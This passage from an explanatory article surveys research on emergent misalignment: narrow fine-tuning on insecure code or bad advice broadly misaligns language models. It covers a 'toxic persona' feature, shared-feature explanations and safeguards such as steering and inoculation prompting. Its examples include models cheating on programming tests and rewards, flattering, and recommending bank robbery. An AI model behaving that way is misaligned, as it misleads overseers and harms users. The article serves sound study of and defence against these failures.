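A general change would be especially easy to learn if the model already contained most of it. Wang and colleagues looked for such a component in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after GPT-4o was trained on bad data. They then added each feature to the original model's activations, or subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations, and checked how the answers changed.

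The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on pre-training text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from human writing, including some who give harmful advice. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens such a character because this makes those answers more probable. The same character also gives harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

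Fine-tuning also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, identified the feature whose activity fell most. That feature is normally most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in all the models tested.

The change is also easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Retraining it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but left it more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

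In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. If it did, the model should misbehave on all sorts of prompts, including those unlike its training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and used the original model's activations to measure how far each was from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score how evil its answers were.

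Prompts closer to the training data received more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.73. When Li and colleagues instead instructed four models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08.

These correlations need some caution because Li and colleagues calculated them from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. The instructed models also varied widely around their average, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69. In the model with −0.66, fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation as instruction did, so distance did not separate the two kinds of misbehaviour in that model.

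A second experiment is harder to reconcile with a single evil persona. Li and colleagues took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in activation space that separates misaligned from aligned answers. Misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. But when they instead removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, misalignment rose to 15.3%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also reports that models trained on insecure code answer differently from ordinary models playing toxic characters.

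These results rule out a single villainous character that behaves the same way in every model, but Wang and colleagues' explanation does not require one. They found several persona features, in different combinations for different datasets, and insecure code produced the most unusual combination. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

### What the prompts have in common

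Another explanation is that when a training prompt and a test prompt share features inside the network, teaching the model a new response to one also changes its response to the other. The Piggyback Hypothesis, from June 2026, is a version of this idea.

A very simple network shows how this could happen. Suppose its tendency to give a bad answer is a weighted sum of a prompt's features. Training it to answer prompt x badly raises the weight of each feature in proportion to that feature's strength in x. The effect on another prompt, z, is then

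change on z = step size × (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + x₃z₃ + …)

Let the features be "asks for advice", "concerns medicine" and "contains the marker that opens a reply", each either 1 or 0. A medical training prompt has all three. A question about investments shares two of them, so the model's tendency to answer it badly rises two-thirds as much as for the medical prompt. A request for code shares only the marker, so the tendency rises one-third as much.

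Real networks are far more complicated, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models with 32 billion parameters. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the answers to different questions would become from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning. They then measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations for each prompt. Combinations of 128 typical shifts on training prompts could approximate the shifts on test prompts, with a similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the directions match exactly.

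Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before training also shifted in more similar ways. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Both models belong to the same family, so the pattern may not hold in others.

The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice. For example, a bad answer about blood donation became part of a program. The code versions caused less misalignment on ordinary questions, with an average drop of 52.5%.

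However, adding a random word or symbol to the end of a question could greatly change how evil the answer was, and distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes. Li and colleagues predicted them better with a direction fitted to the scores of earlier answers, which gave correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated which part of a prompt the changed behaviour depends on. They begin with a harmless case in which OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when it played a nerdy character, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. Zhao and colleagues trained two models on each of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and cheating on programming tests, and repeated each experiment with 15 different system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

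Narrowness here is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The further a system prompt moved the model's activations from their default state before training, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. The goblin behaviour appeared under almost all prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly under the training prompt alone when it was learned under some of the more unusual prompts.

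Zhao and colleagues then replaced some of the fine-tuned model's activations with those from before fine-tuning. This had the most effect at the system prompt in models with narrow behaviour, and at the markers that open the assistant's reply in models with broad behaviour. Those markers occur in every conversation, and OpenAI's assistant feature is also strongest there. The feature that prompts share may therefore be the model's default character, in which case the second and third explanations would partly overlap.

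An intervention by Zhao and colleagues gives this some support. Before the main training, they taught one model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt. Narrowness then fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for later cheating, and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery. But the narrowness of flattery also fell to 16.9 after a control procedure that hardly brought the prompt closer to the default, so extra training probably caused some of the change.

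### Keeping the change narrow

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need to prevent broad misalignment without blocking what the customer wants the model to learn. Kaczér and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared several safeguards applied during training. One adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = loss on the training examples + λ × difference from the original model's predictions

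A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training doesn't have to build it into the weights. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant" instead. The developer removes the direction or the prompt after training. The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary examples, chosen either at random or by a method described below.

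| Safeguard | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Allows narrow misalignment | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on difference | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Preventive steering | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random ordinary examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected ordinary examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

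The penalty works against any large change in behaviour, including a harmless one. It performed badly on an artificial arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its usual answers. Preventive steering and inoculation could make reinforcement learning fail completely. Inoculation also protected a 7-billion-parameter model less well than a larger one. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* adds that a fixed prompt during training can make the learned behaviour depend on that prompt. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from testing the model without the prompt.

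Ordinary examples have a different effect because they show the model where the new behaviour should stop. As with the bird photographs, a rule that takes more bits to describe can still give a lower total if it saves bits on enough examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow change takes 200 more bits to describe than a general one but saves 2 bits on each ordinary example. The narrow change then has the lower total once there are more than 100 ordinary examples, or more than 20 if it saves 10 bits on each.

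Kaczér and colleagues' selection method looks for these more informative examples. They scored each one by how badly misaligned models predicted its answer compared with an aligned model:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model

A small constant in the denominator prevents extreme scores. The misaligned models had been trained on subjects other than the one being tested, so a company could prepare them before seeing a customer's data. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the researchers removed the refusals. They considered the remaining examples the best safeguard overall, but say no method is perfect yet.

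In a related result, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six small models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, when ordinary conversations made up half of the training data. But Wang and colleagues found that a dataset with 75% correct health advice could still cause mild misalignment. The studies used different models and tests, which may explain part of the difference, but correct answers on the same subject also give a model less information than ordinary conversations do about where bad behaviour should stop. A model can fit a mixture of good and bad health advice by giving bad advice some of the time on every subject.

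Zhao and colleagues tried a penalty that preserves the behaviour of a chosen reference character. In reinforcement learning, it cut the rate of cheating on the reward from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty had interfered with some harmless learning, so the choice of what to preserve may matter, but nobody has compared the two penalties on the same tasks.
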